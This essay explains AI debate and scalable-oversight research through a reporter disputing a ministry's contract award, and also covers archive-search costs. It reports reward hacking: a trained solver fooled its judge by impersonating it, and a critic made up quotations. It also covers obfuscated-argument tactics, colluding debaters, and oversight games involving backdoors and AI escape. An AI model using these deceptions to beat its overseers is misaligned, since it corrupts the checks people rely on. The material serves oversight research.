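A reporter therefore needs perhaps thirty times the compute that the ministry's computation took, but she doesn't have to match everything the ministry owns. If scoring an award takes a dollar's worth of compute, disputing it might take her tens of dollars' worth.

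A critic saves even more work when most of the ministry's effort went into finding a solution. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also cover claims that come with a proposed solution and an argument for it, and T then counts only the steps needed to check the argument. If a ministry uses a data centre for a year to plan a road network, a critic who wants to dispute the plan has to go through its justification but doesn't have to repeat the search. The weakness is that the ministry decides how long the justification is.

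### Judges who disagree and forecasts that involve chance

People often give different answers to the same question, and some computations involve chance, which a liar can exploit. Suppose the ministry simulates thirty years of road repairs, and each winter has an even chance of being mild. A liar could present a simulation with thirty mild winters, which makes a badly built road look cheap. Each mild winter is plausible on its own, but the chance of all thirty is about one in a billion. Irving and colleagues had no general solution.

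Brown-Cohen and colleagues solved it by having the debaters produce the random numbers together. Each side picks a number between 0 and 1 without knowing the other's, and they add the two and keep only the fractional part. The result is random as long as one side picks honestly. In each step, the debater who writes out the computation also states the probability of each outcome, and the opponent can stop the debate if a stated probability is wrong.

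In one example of how the debate handles human judgement, a debater reviews research on caffeine and learning. The debater leaves out one study because of a flaw in its methods, and estimates that 75% of people would agree that the flaw exists. If the opponent objects, the judge asks a number of people, and the debater wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75%.

The number of people the judge has to ask doesn't grow with the length of the computation, but it grows with the square of K, which measures how sensitive the result is to small shifts in people's answers. With the constants in the published protocol, the judge would need about 20 million answers even for K = 1, far more than a court could ask for. Brown-Cohen and colleagues probably didn't try to make this number small, and a computer-checked version of the proof uses different constants.

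The method also assumes that the debaters can predict human judgements very accurately. If the ministry's system predicts them better than the reporter's does, she may stop the debate at the wrong step and lose an honest case. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list as open problems how to make the method work with weaker assumptions about the debaters and with judges who are wrong about some questions.

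### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Doubly-efficient debate requires someone to write out the whole argument in steps that people could judge, which is often impossible. An experienced engineer may be rightly confident that a bridge design is unsafe but unable to justify this in steps a layperson could follow. The 2018 proposal seemed to avoid this problem because the debaters only had to spell out the disputed part.

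In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano reported in *Debate update* that this hope had failed in debates between people. They and their colleagues had debaters argue about physics problems, such as how an iceberg floats or what happens to a train on a circular track. A dishonest debater could often build an argument for a wrong answer in which neither side could find the mistake, although both knew there was one. The researchers called these obfuscated arguments.

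One example uses the product of two huge secret primes, which nobody knows how to factor quickly. A fast test shows that the number isn't prime but doesn't reveal its factors. A liar claims that the number is prime and splits this into two claims, that it has no divisor in the lower half of the possible range and that it has none in the upper half. Her opponent knows that at least one of these is false, but he would have to find a factor to say which. He has to guess, and the liar then splits the half he chose in the same way. This repeats until one number is left for the judge to check. It almost certainly doesn't divide the original number, so the liar wins without knowing which of her claims were false.

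A liar can also use the opposite tactic against an honest debater who gives a long proof that the fast test is reliable. The liar says that some step is wrong but he can't tell which. The judge hears the same complaint in both debates, and nearly every step she checks is correct. Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would cause trouble, because the honest side could explain that divisors are hard to find, so failing to find one proves little. They saw no such way to tell their physics arguments apart.

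They also describe how a liar can build such an argument. She picks a supporting claim that would probably be true if her answer were right and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong. The claim must sound like something an honest person would say, and it must help her case if the judge accepts it. She then supports that claim with others chosen the same way, and repeats this many times. If her answer is wrong, she ends up with many false claims that sound reasonable, and she can use them to defend almost anything without working out which ones are false. A language model could follow this method as well as a person, and much faster.

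Suppose the ministry defends its contract by saying that Alder's road will be the cheapest over thirty years. The ministry offers to justify any part of this forecast on request, but doesn't write it all out. The forecast depends on a million assumptions about traffic, weather and repairs. The reporter has good reason to think it is wrong, because Birch's roads needed half as many repairs, but she can't say which assumptions cause the error. If a hundred of the million are wrong, a judge who checks a hundred at random has about a 1% chance of finding one.

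Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the honest debater has limited compute, people can essentially trust only conclusions it could verify with that compute. They make an exception for robust arguments, where random checks are enough. Otherwise, the debater's compute limits what people can safely believe, even if the judge has to read very little.

### Estimates in place of a search

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed the rules so that the honest side no longer has to find the flaw. With the ministry as the prover and the reporter as the estimator, a debate goes like this:

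1. The ministry splits its claim into a few smaller claims.
2. The reporter estimates how likely each of them is to be true, alone and in combination.
3. The ministry picks one whose estimate it thinks is wrong, and says whether the estimate is too high or too low.
4. They repeat this with the claim it picked, until the claim is simple enough for the judge to settle.

The ministry earns points in proportion to the error in the reporter's estimate, but only if it got the direction of the error right. It also earns points if her estimates in one round contradict those from the round before.

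Suppose that one of ten smaller claims is false and neither side can tell which. The reporter gives each a 90% chance of being true. Any claim the ministry picks is probably true, so her estimate is only ten percentage points too low. If the ministry uses the same trick on that claim, the next error is about one point. The ministry earns almost nothing, whereas under the old rules it would probably have won. If neither side can find the flaw, the ministry loses because it is the prover, just as the state loses in court when it has to prove its case and can't.

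An honest prover must still be able to win, which requires its argument to be stable. An argument is stable with parameter ρ if, when each smaller claim has at most an ε probability of being wrong, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ × ε. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of published studies found effective. The majority would disappear only if a sixth of all studies, or a quarter of the favourable ones, were wrong. For the majority to be wrong with certainty, each favourable study must therefore have a 25% chance of being wrong, so ρ is 4.

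By the same reasoning, an argument with a hundred links, all of them necessary, has a ρ of 100. An estimator that is off by only one percentage point on each link can reject the whole argument. The prover can't name an estimate that is badly wrong, so even an honest prover loses. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because their rules don't distinguish true arguments of this kind from false ones. For mathematical claims, where every step matters, they suggest proofs that a computer can check.

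This helps the reporter when the ministry has to defend itself. It would hurt her if she were the prover, because an accusation often depends on a series of links that must all hold, such as the holding companies between Alder and the minister's friend. But a register entry or a contract can settle each of those links directly, so she wouldn't need the estimates.

### How much the estimator has to compute

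In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' theorem, the honest estimator's effort is the prover's multiplied by roughly q × 2^(3q) × n × d² ÷ η², though they describe the two as comparable. q is the number of smaller claims per round, n the length of the question, d the number of rounds, and η the advantage the estimator can leave a liar. The factor 2^(3q) is 64 with two smaller claims per round and about a billion with ten.

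The term η also has to be smaller than the reward an honest prover can count on, which is 1/ρ^(d+1). If ρ is 4 and the debate has three rounds, that reward is 1/256, and dividing by η² multiplies the estimator's effort by at least 65,000. These are upper limits from a proof, and a better estimator might need much less. But stability and low estimator effort conflict, because an argument becomes stable by relying on many independent pieces of evidence, and the estimator's effort grows exponentially with the number of pieces in a round.

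An outside critic faces two further difficulties. First, the estimator in the theorem repeatedly queries the prover's strategy. An AI company that trains both debaters can arrange this easily, but a reporter would need a copy of the ministry's system. Second, the proof shows only that a good estimator exists. Its procedure for constructing one uses the correct answers, which would take exponential compute to obtain. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say this procedure can't be run, and they hope that training will find good estimators instead.

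The guarantee also applies only to the average over many questions. Under it, a prover who often gives wrong answers receives less reward than an honest one, so training should favour honesty. The judge can still be wrong in any particular case, and a ministry that answers truthfully about thousands of small contracts might lie only about the largest.

The main theorem of the 2025 preprint had an error that the people who wrote the proof missed, although nobody had tried to hide it. The theorem's definition of stability used conditional probabilities, meaning how likely each smaller claim is given the answers to others. The corrected definition limits how much the probability of each claim, considered by itself, can change. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and the corrected version dates from 23 July 2026.

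### If neither side is honest

The theorems show that an honest debater can win, but they don't ensure that anyone honest takes part. In AI training, a developer can run two copies of the same model against each other, so a liar faces an equally strong opponent. Irving and colleagues warn that a much stronger debater may be able to lie in ways that the other can't refute. This could happen in a debate between a ministry and a newspaper, which are rarely equally strong.

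The two debaters could also cooperate. Irving and colleagues decided against rewarding both when both seem honest, because the two could then agree on a consistent lie. The same problem would arise if a ministry supplied both debaters for a public hearing, and it might arise if a reporter rented her system from the company she was accusing. Even an open-weight model on her own computer could have a secret loyalty that makes it overlook certain flaws.

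Sometimes the accuser is lying. A government could accuse an independent election commission of miscounting and publish a long, false analysis as evidence. The commission, as the honest side, would have to recompute the analysis to find the wrong step, and a rich accuser could publish a new analysis every week.

Debate also works only if the power-holder answers, which a court can insist on and a newspaper can't.

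### If the two sides see different evidence

The theorems assume that both debaters and the judge have access to the same data. Irving and colleagues point out that the evidence debaters reveal must be impossible to fake, and that debating the result of a coin toss is useless if no one ever shows the coin. An accusation about an unrecorded phone call has the same problem.

The contract debate ended with an address in Birch's bid. If only the ministry had a copy of the bid, it could have changed the address. If Birch also had a copy, and it showed a different address, the judge would have to decide which copy was genuine, and splitting the claim further would not help her. A cryptographic fingerprint of each bid, published on the day the bids came in, would show which copy was genuine, but someone has to require this before there is a dispute.

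If the ministry refused to let the reporter see the bid, she couldn't score it and would have to guess in every round. Her chance of reaching item 23 would be 1 in 64. Her chance of reaching a single false entry among a million records would be about one in a million, and more compute wouldn't improve it.

### When the critic has to match the power-holder

The compute an honest critic needs depends mainly on what she already knows. If the clerk has told her that the ministry misjudged the location of Birch's depot, she can pick the half containing item 23 in every round and ignore the other 63 items. She needs hardly any compute, even if the ministry's calculation had a billion steps.

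If the ministry has written out its whole argument but the error could be anywhere, she has to check every step, which takes as much work as carrying the steps out. That is manageable for one contract, but a company could defend a claim about its newest model with a computation as large as the model's training, and very few critics would have the resources to repeat it.

Her task is hardest when the ministry doesn't write out the argument and uses its compute to obscure the flaw, because being right then can't make up for having less compute. Under the older rules, she may have to solve a problem that nobody can solve. Under the prover-estimator rules, she needs more compute than the ministry used for its side of the debate, and possibly a copy of its system.

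The power-holder has some control over which of these situations the critic faces, and an AI system can write a longer justification with little effort. A court or a parliament could limit this by accepting only complete written arguments up to a certain length, which would set in advance how much the critic might have to check. This would block some honest decisions whose justifications are too long.

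A debate needs only one honest critic with enough compute, because everyone else can act as a judge. Besides a newspaper, that critic could be Birch, which lost a contract and has both the motive and the money to dispute the score. An opposition party or a foreign university might take on cases where no rival firm exists. But if a ministry makes 40,000 awards a year, all these critics together can't afford to recompute most of them, and they have to choose which awards to dispute before they know which are corrupt.

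## Experiments in which weaker judges check stronger systems

The theorems about debate assume that the judge gets the last small question right. A citizen or a small AI model may get it wrong, especially when the arguments come from a much stronger system. To find out how often, researchers test weak judges on questions whose answers the researchers already know. According to Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, debate helped weak judges in the main 2024 experiments when the debaters could quote a text hidden from the judge, but helped little or not at all when the judge could see everything.

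### Measuring the gap with Elo ratings

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, described the gap between checker and checked with Elo ratings, which come from chess. The difference between two ratings predicts how often the weaker player wins:

chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(gap ÷ 400))

Players with equal ratings each win half the time, and a player rated 400 points lower wins about 9% of games. To measure general ability, Engels and colleagues used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. If two models are 400 points apart, visitors would prefer the weaker model's answer about 9% of the time.

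Up to 14 models played four games, each between an overseer and an opponent that tries to get past it. In Mafia, five villagers have to work out which player is secretly eliminating them. In Debate, a judge reads three rounds of argument between two debaters who defend opposite answers. In Backdoor Code, one model gives a working program a hidden flaw that only a particular input triggers, and another model inspects the program. In Wargames, one model plays an AI trying to escape from a fictional company, another plays its monitor, and a third narrates the story and decides whether the AI got out.

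For each game, Engels and colleagues fitted lines that show how skill in each role rises with general ability. They used these lines to estimate how well a weak model could oversee a much stronger one in stages. A trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then counts as trusted and checks the next. Every stage has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage.

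Suppose the trusted model checks a system 400 points above it, in a game that gives overseers a 300-point advantage over equally capable opponents. If a point of general ability is worth a point of skill in the game, the trusted model is effectively 100 points behind and succeeds 36% of the time. Adding a model halfway between them creates two stages, and the overseer is 100 points ahead in each. Each stage then succeeds 64% of the time, and both succeed 41% of the time. With a third stage, the chance that all of them succeed falls to 38%. Without the built-in advantage, the chance of success is 9% with one stage and 6% with two, so extra stages help only when the game already favours the overseer.

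With the best number of stages, the estimated chance of successful oversight at a gap of 400 points was 51.7% for Debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames. Debate's figure is much higher largely because a judge who picks a side at random is right 50% of the time, whereas random players almost never win the other games. At this gap, the debate improved the judge's estimated chance of being right by less than two percentage points over guessing.

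These figures come from extending the fitted lines beyond the data, because the strongest and weakest models in the sample were only 274 points apart. Engels and colleagues tested single stages and never ran a whole chain. They also told the models to deceive instead of training them to, drew only 20 questions from each debate dataset, and used backdoors that would often be obvious to people. The percentages are therefore poor forecasts of how often real oversight would fail.

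On most of the debate datasets, judges with greater general ability made better decisions, but stronger debaters didn't mislead them more often. In Backdoor Code, more capable models produced more working backdoors, but those backdoors were no more likely to escape detection than weaker models' working backdoors. In mathematics, however, Zhou and colleagues found that stronger models' mistakes were harder to spot, so a checker shouldn't assume that errors stay equally easy to detect as models improve.

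The rating also leaves out the amount of compute, so the gap is zero even if a ministry runs ten thousand copies of a model and a newspaper runs one.

### When a critic helps the judge

Elasky and colleagues tested whether a critic helps a weaker model judge a stronger model's answers. The strong model answered a problem and argued for its answer. A critic, also played by the strong model, then said whether it agreed and why, and the weaker model judged whether the answer was right. They used 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, which require inferring a rule from examples of coloured grids. The judge saw the whole problem and the proposed answer.

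Judges' scores are macro-F1 on a 100-point scale, which gives equal weight to recognising right answers and recognising wrong ones, so a judge who approves everything scores poorly. In the table, a number followed by B is a model's size in billions of parameters, and the gain is the judge's score after a debate with a critic minus its score after an argument from one side only.

| Task | Strong model | Judge | Strong model solves alone | Judge solves alone | Gain from debate |
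|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 74% | 65% | +14.0 (+7.3 with a simpler prompt) |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 68% | 59% | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65% | 52% | −0.2 (not significant) |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 63% | 13% | +14.0 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 29% | +15.7 |

In the three pairings that gained, the critic was better than the lone judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic had no real advantage over the judge. The judges also did less of their own work when they had a critic. Without a critic, gpt-oss-20B worked through the problem itself in 67–82% of its correct verdicts, depending on the format, but with one it did so in only 16–31%. It tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead.

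Most of the gain came from judges approving fewer wrong answers, and approving a wrong answer is the error that matters most to someone checking official claims. Judges in the three successful pairings made this error 7 to 10 percentage points less often. Nearly all of this reduction came from the critic's first statement. When Elasky and colleagues left out the rebuttals, the judges reached the same verdict in 94–99% of cases. A checker short of compute could therefore run one critique and skip the rest of the debate.

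Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge. But their condition makes sense, and it limits what a newsroom can gain. If a reporter already uses the best model she can run as the judge, a second copy acting as critic will probably have no advantage over it. She would gain more from a critic if she judged the claims herself or used a small model on her laptop as the judge.

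Debate did worse on harder questions. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 620 expert-level questions on which two strong models disagreed and exactly one was right. The main judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, answered 19.6% of them correctly on their own. After reading a debate between the two models, they were right 49.2% of the time, about the same as choosing between the models at random. When each model explained its answer without responding to the other, the judges were right 57.0% of the time.

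The judges were right most often, 62.1% of the time, when the advisers worked together to find the point on which they disagreed and could change their minds. The judge contributed little. Once the advisers agreed, GPT-4o-mini accepted their answer more than 99% of the time, including when both were wrong. The better adviser in each pair was right 64.6% of the time by itself, so judges who knew which one it was would have done slightly better by always following it.

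This procedure assumes that both advisers are honest, so it can't settle a dispute between a ministry and a newspaper. But a reporter could use it on her own evidence. With two open-weight models from different developers, GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking, the judges reached 67.6% when the models cooperated and 46.3% when they debated. The reporter could ask two such models to read the clerk's draft tender, then check only the passages on which they disagreed. She would still need a way to catch mistakes that both made.

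### People as judges

The final judge in a dispute over public money is usually a person, and Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested human judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They recruited 507 people online, about a hundred for each of five conditions, and asked them about little-known developments in science and technology. Each person read two statements about a topic, such as supersonic aircraft, and picked the one they thought was true. In the debate condition, they then read an exchange in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 took three short turns each, and chose again. About half of the participants started with a false belief about the topic in general.

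Debate raised participants' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI system argued for one of the statements and participants could question it, accuracy stayed about the same, at 51.3% before and 48.8% after. So hearing the other side helped, but participants still chose the false one of the two statements more than four times in ten after the debate.

Carro and colleagues raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3% by combining individual answers into group verdicts after the experiment, giving more weight to confident people. Discussion after the debate did not measurably improve accuracy. People who rated their confidence at 75 out of 100 or higher were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for everybody. A citizens' panel on the road contracts could use this by recording each member's verdict and confidence before members talk to one another. However, the groups were small, and nobody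 had tried to make them confident in a falsehood, as a ministry would.

Access to more information doesn't always make people better judges. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, studied people who knew that an AI system was usually but not always right. In their first study, 192 participants answered difficult questions with help from a version of GPT-4 that was right on 75% of them. Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This didn't change overall accuracy, but it improved accuracy on the questions the model had got wrong. In the second study, participants researched the model's answers online, and one group also received research guidance from the model. Both groups became more confident in the model's answers, even false ones.

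Recchia and colleagues also re-examined earlier experiments in which people with an AI assistant had beaten both unaided people and the assistant alone. They found that the assisted people probably did well partly because they knew things the model didn't. On factual questions, those who went beyond one exchange with the model were less likely to answer correctly. People may have succeeded partly by answering when they knew and deferring to the model when they didn't. A local reporter knows things that no model knows, such as which builder went to school with the minister, but she has less of an advantage in judging a traffic forecast.

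### Small AI models as judges

Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to AI judges. Without any instruction about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, although this drop could be due to chance. Other commercial models changed little, and most started with high scores, probably because the facts were in their training data.

All three open-weight judges were less accurate after reading both sides. Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, no better than guessing. The declines for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B weren't statistically significant. These models have four to eight billion parameters and were old by the time of the study. They are a fair test of what an activist can run on a cheap computer, but not of the best open models. Carro and colleagues wrote the statements themselves and did not have experts check them, which adds some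 uncertainty to all their figures.

Adding judges does not reliably make up for weak ones. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, panels of seven judges did no better than panels of three. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. The researchers had told one or two of the copies to start from a false belief, and the copies tended to follow the majority whether or not it was right. In the consensus panels, judges in the minority changed their answer 54% of the time, and judges in the majority only 5% of the time. Discussion helped only when the judges were models from different developers with different personas. With seven such judges, it raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%.

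Extra copies of one model therefore add little independent judgement, and that is true of the power-holder's copies too. A ministry with ten thousand copies can search and write far more than a newspaper, but it doesn't get ten thousand separate opinions on whether an argument will fool a reader.

### Systems that train against their judge

In the experiments so far, nobody had trained the strong system to win over the particular judge it faced, as a power-holder could. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured the effect of such training in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). They trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash to solve competition-style mathematics problems, and rewarded it when a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged its answer correct. The judge solved about two-thirds of the problems itself, and it stayed fixed while the solver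 learned.

The solver first got better at mathematics and then at fooling the judge, so its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. It declared problems flawed, used an authoritative tone, and impersonated the judge or the opposing debater in its comments. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its answers included such impersonation. The tricks also worked on problems it had not trained on, so they exploited general weaknesses in the judge.

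Kenton and colleagues then added a critic, the same model in a second role, which was rewarded when the judge rejected the solution. The judge stayed reliable for much longer. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the reward came from an answer key. Most of the benefit was stability, which matters because without an answer key nobody can tell when accuracy starts to fall and training should stop.

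They also weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than fifty words. The solver learned to fool it sooner, and one critique gave less protection than before. Adding a rebuttal from the solver brought accuracy nearly back to that of the normal judge with a critic. Elasky and colleagues found instead that rebuttals add nothing. The results perhaps differ because the strong models in the Elasky study had not been trained against the judge.

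The critic also received a reward for winning, and against the weakened judge it routinely made up quotations and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the question. The judge was often persuaded. In early trials without a word limit, the critic won almost every exchange by writing at length, because the judge favoured long texts. Kenton and colleagues limited critiques to between 50 and 150 words, which kept the contest balanced but left less room to explain a subtle error.

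One preliminary result is that critics that did not learn during training gave no better results than having no critic at all. This is especially unwelcome for outside checkers, because a newspaper that downloads a model and uses it unchanged is relying on such a critic. As with any automatic test, keeping the choice of model secret gives the reporter some protection, but she can't afford to keep retraining it.

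### How a checker with open weights compares

Scott Alexander estimates that open models are about six months behind closed ones, which suggests a modest handicap for a checker limited to open weights. None of these experiments isolates the effect of a six-month gap. The closest had Claude Opus 4.5 judge its successor, Opus 4.6. Opus 4.5 gained 15.7 points from a critic, but that critic was Opus 4.6, and an open-weights checker would have no such critic against a closed system.

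The size of model she can run probably matters more than the delay. In the sample that Engels and colleagues used in early 2025, the strongest open-weight model, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, was 122 Elo points behind the strongest closed one. By the Elo formula, people would prefer its answer to the closed model's about a third of the time. The smallest open-weight model, with 3 billion parameters, was 274 points behind, which lowers that to about one time in six. The larger model needs much more expensive hardware. Size also mattered among the Qwen judges, where a critic helped the model with 35 billion parameters but not the one with 4 billion.

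A newspaper that can rent enough computing power to run the best open model, even for a few hours, is therefore in a much better position than one that depends on a laptop. Judging one answer uses few tokens, so the newspaper may be able to afford checks on a handful of important claims. The price rises quickly if it also needs a critic and several different models for each claim.

The experiments provide less evidence about critics weaker than the system they criticise, which is the usual position of a newspaper facing a government. The studies by Elasky, Carro, Kenton and their respective colleagues each used the same model on both sides. Elasky and colleagues' proposed condition compares the critic with the judge, so a critic weaker than the system might still help an even weaker judge. They didn't test this, and Irving and colleagues' warning that a much stronger debater may lie in ways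 the other can't refute still applies.

### Questions without an answer key

Researchers could score all these judges because they knew the correct answers. A puzzle has one correct grid, a program passes or fails its tests, and a mathematics problem has a numerical answer. In the code and puzzle experiments, the judge also had all the information it needed. If a judge had to decide whether a ministry worded a tender to favour the minister's friend, researchers would have no answer key, and the judge might not have access to the ministry document that would settle the question.

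Without known answers, a reporter also can't tell whether her own judge is right 90% of the time or 57%. Elasky and colleagues recommend testing on similar cases before relying on debate, to see whether the critic does better than the judge and whether the judge checks the critic's claims. For corruption in public contracts, she could use old court cases, with the verdicts as the known answers. The cases would have to be recent enough not to be in the models' training data. They would also include only schemes that somebody caught, so a good score would be weak evidence of how well the judge would do on better-hidden ones.

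## Searching for evidence that nobody hands over

The judges in these experiments always had a particular answer in front of them. A reporter who suspects a ministry of corruption may have a million records and no idea which of them, if any, shows an abuse. She can check any one record in a minute, but she has to find the right one first.

### Why quick checks don't make a quick search

Suppose exactly one of the million records shows the abuse and the records are in no useful order. That record is equally likely to be anywhere in the pile, so she will open about half a million on average to find it, or (N + 1)/2 for N records. No method does better, because a harmless record gives no clue to where the abusive one is. At a minute each, half a million checks take about 8,300 hours, or more than four years of full-time work. If no record shows an abuse, she learns this only after opening them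 all. Proof systems don't help much either, since a claim about one record in a million is not robust.

If the records are in alphabetical order and she knows the name she wants, she can halve the number left to search with each lookup, much as the debaters halved Birch's score, and twenty lookups are enough for a million records. Each check takes as long as before, but she needs far fewer of them because the order suits her question and she knows what name to look for.

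The search is also shorter if there are more abuses to find. If 100 of the million records are abusive, she will find the first after about 9,900 lookups on average, and a critic can stop there.

Searching is easy to divide up, so a thousand copies of a model finish in a thousandth of the time one copy takes. A checker's lack of compute therefore matters much more when she has to search than when she compares two names. The power-holder also decides how many records there are to search.

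### How large a sample has to be

As with the ministry's 40,000 awards, a random sample can replace a full search if abuses are common. If 1% of the records are abusive, the chance that 299 random picks are all harmless is 0.99 multiplied by itself 299 times, or just under 5%. Rarer abuses need much larger samples:

| Abusive records in a million | Random records to read for a 95% chance of finding one |
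|---|---|
| 10,000 | 299 |
| 100 | about 30,000 |
| 1 | 950,000 |

With a single abusive record, her chance of finding it is simply the share of the archive she reads.

The figures in the table apply only if she recognises every abuse she reads. If she overlooks half of them, she needs to read about 600 records instead of 299, and if only one record is abusive, she can't have a 95% chance of catching it even by reading everything. Finding no abuse in 299 records is also weak evidence that there is none, because that result is still consistent with almost 10,000 abuses.

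She can do better by sampling by money spent instead of by record. Suppose one corrupt road contract accounts for 5% of the ministry's spending. If she picks contracts at random with probability proportional to their value, 59 picks give her a 95% chance of hitting it, no matter how many small contracts there are. The ministry can weaken this method by splitting the road into many small contracts, though it then has more paperwork to explain.

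### Filters and false alarms

Instead of sampling, she can have a program read every record and flag the suspicious ones. Suppose 100 of the million records are abusive, and the program flags 95% of these and 1% of the harmless ones. It then flags 95 abusive records and 9,999 harmless ones, so fewer than one in a hundred flagged records is abusive. Most flags are false because there are about ten thousand times as many harmless records as abusive ones.

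At ten minutes per flag, a person would need about 1,700 hours to check all the flags. A critic who wants only one good example would find a real abuse after about 105 flags on average, which is about 18 hours of work. Without the program, she would have to open about 9,900 records to find one.

Reducing false alarms helps much more than catching the last few abuses. If the program caught all 100 abuses, she would have five more real flags but still almost 10,000 false ones. If it instead flagged only 0.1% of the harmless records, she would have about 1,095 flags, 95 of them real. Running a second program with the same error rates on the original flags would leave about 90 real ones and 100 false ones, if the two programs' errors were independent. They often won't be, because both are likely to flag an unusual but innocent contract.

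She can estimate the number of false alarms by checking some of the flagged records, but the abuses the program missed are much harder to count. In this example, there are five among almost 990,000 unflagged records, so even a sample of several thousand would probably contain none.

### A budget for reading ten million documents

A language model can act as the program that does the flagging, and it can read archives that no newsroom could. Take ten million documents with an average of 2,000 tokens each, or 20 billion tokens in total. As a rough guide to prices in 2026, assume that a small model costs 10 cents per million tokens it reads and 40 cents per million it writes, and that a strong model costs $3 and $15. The rest is arithmetic:

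| Job | Small model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Read ten million documents | $2,000 | $60,000 |
| Write ten million documents of the same length | $8,000 | $300,000 |

A newspaper could afford to have a small model read the whole archive, and a large newspaper might pay for a strong model if the story were important enough. A one-word verdict on each document adds almost nothing to the cost, but 500 tokens of reasoning per document would at least double it. The model would also have to read the archive again for every new question, unless it extracts the names, dates and sums the first time and stores them in a database.

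The reporters' time costs much more than the small model. If the model wrongly flags 1% of the documents, the reporters have 100,000 false alarms to go through. At ten minutes each, this takes almost 17,000 hours, which costs $500,000 at $30 an hour. Having the strong model reread the flagged documents first would cost about $600. If it dismissed 95% of the false alarms, a person could go through the remaining 5,000 in about 830 hours. So a checker with little money does best to run the small model on everything and the strong model on what the small one flags, and to have people read only what remains.

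### When decoys help the power-holder

Someone in power can also make the search harder by adding harmless documents to hide the important ones. Copying existing files is easy, but software can find and remove duplicates, so a serious attempt requires new text.

At the prices above, a ministry that uses a small model to write ten million decoys pays $8,000. If the reporter's small model can tell that a decoy is irrelevant by reading it, her bill goes up by only $2,000. She has the advantage in this case because AI companies charge more for writing than for reading. The ministry has the advantage if it takes a strong model to recognise the decoys, because the extra reading then costs her $60,000.

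The ministry gains much more if she has to make outside inquiries about some of the decoys. A memo might mention a payment to a consultant who may or may not exist, and a 20-minute call to find out costs her about $10. Writing a decoy costs the ministry 0.08 cents and reading it costs her 0.02 cents, a difference of 0.06 cents. One call cancels this difference for almost 17,000 decoys. If one decoy in a thousand leads to a call, she has to make 10,000 calls, which cost $100,000. Even if each inquiry cost only the 18 cents that the agent in VEX-Bench spent on fact-checking an article, the ministry would spend less than she does once more than about one decoy in 300 needed an inquiry.

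In practice she would stop after a few dozen of the 10,000 phone calls and probably miss the real abuse, which is what the ministry wants. The ministry could also hope that she publishes a decoy. If the story about the consultant turned out to be wrong, readers would have reason to doubt her next one.

Convincing decoys are hard to produce, even if false records are easy to write. A false payment has to match a bank statement, the ministry usually doesn't control the bank, and a reporter with both sets of records can use a program to compare them. Officials who plant thousands of false records may also be committing a crime, and some of their colleagues may know about it. Genuine documents that are vague but suggestive are safer decoys, and the ministry already has plenty of them.

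### Searches of leaked archives

Journalists have searched large archives with AI for years, and the best results have come from narrow questions. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ), which coordinates newsrooms working on the same leak, often looks for passports because they can show who is behind an offshore company. Reporters used to search for file names and phrases such as "date of expiration". According to *Passports Are Key to Uncovering Offshore Secrecy*, published by the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN), this took weeks. The searches missed badly scanned passports and turned up many other documents that contained the same phrases.

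ICIJ and researchers in Norway therefore trained an image recognition model on hand-labelled documents to find passports. In one investigation with more than 110,000 documents, staff narrowed the search to the 75,000 that contained images. The model flagged about 1,000 images. Journalists reviewed each one three times and found about 500 different passports in 3,000 short reviews. In tests, 86% of the model's flags were correct, and the developers estimated that it found every passport page. That estimate is less certain, because a test can only include passports that somebody has already found.

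The model processes up to 500 pages a minute on a machine with one graphics processor. At that speed, ten million pages would take about two weeks, which a small newsroom could afford. But passports are unusually easy to find because governments print them in a standard format. Records of bribes have no standard format, so they are harder to find.

GIJN's *Leveraging AI and Technology to Investigate Power* describes how ICIJ obtained more than eight million reports of harm for the Implant Files, its 2018 investigation of medical devices. Some deaths were hard to find because the reports used phrases like "the patient expired" and the manufacturers had classified the cases as malfunctions or injuries. The journalists used a model trained to recognise such descriptions and compared its results with the manufacturers' classifications. They found and fact-checked more than 2,100 deaths that the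 official categories had obscured, about one in every 3,800 reports. The search worked partly because each report contained both the description and the label that contradicted it, so reporters could spot a mismatch without outside inquiries.

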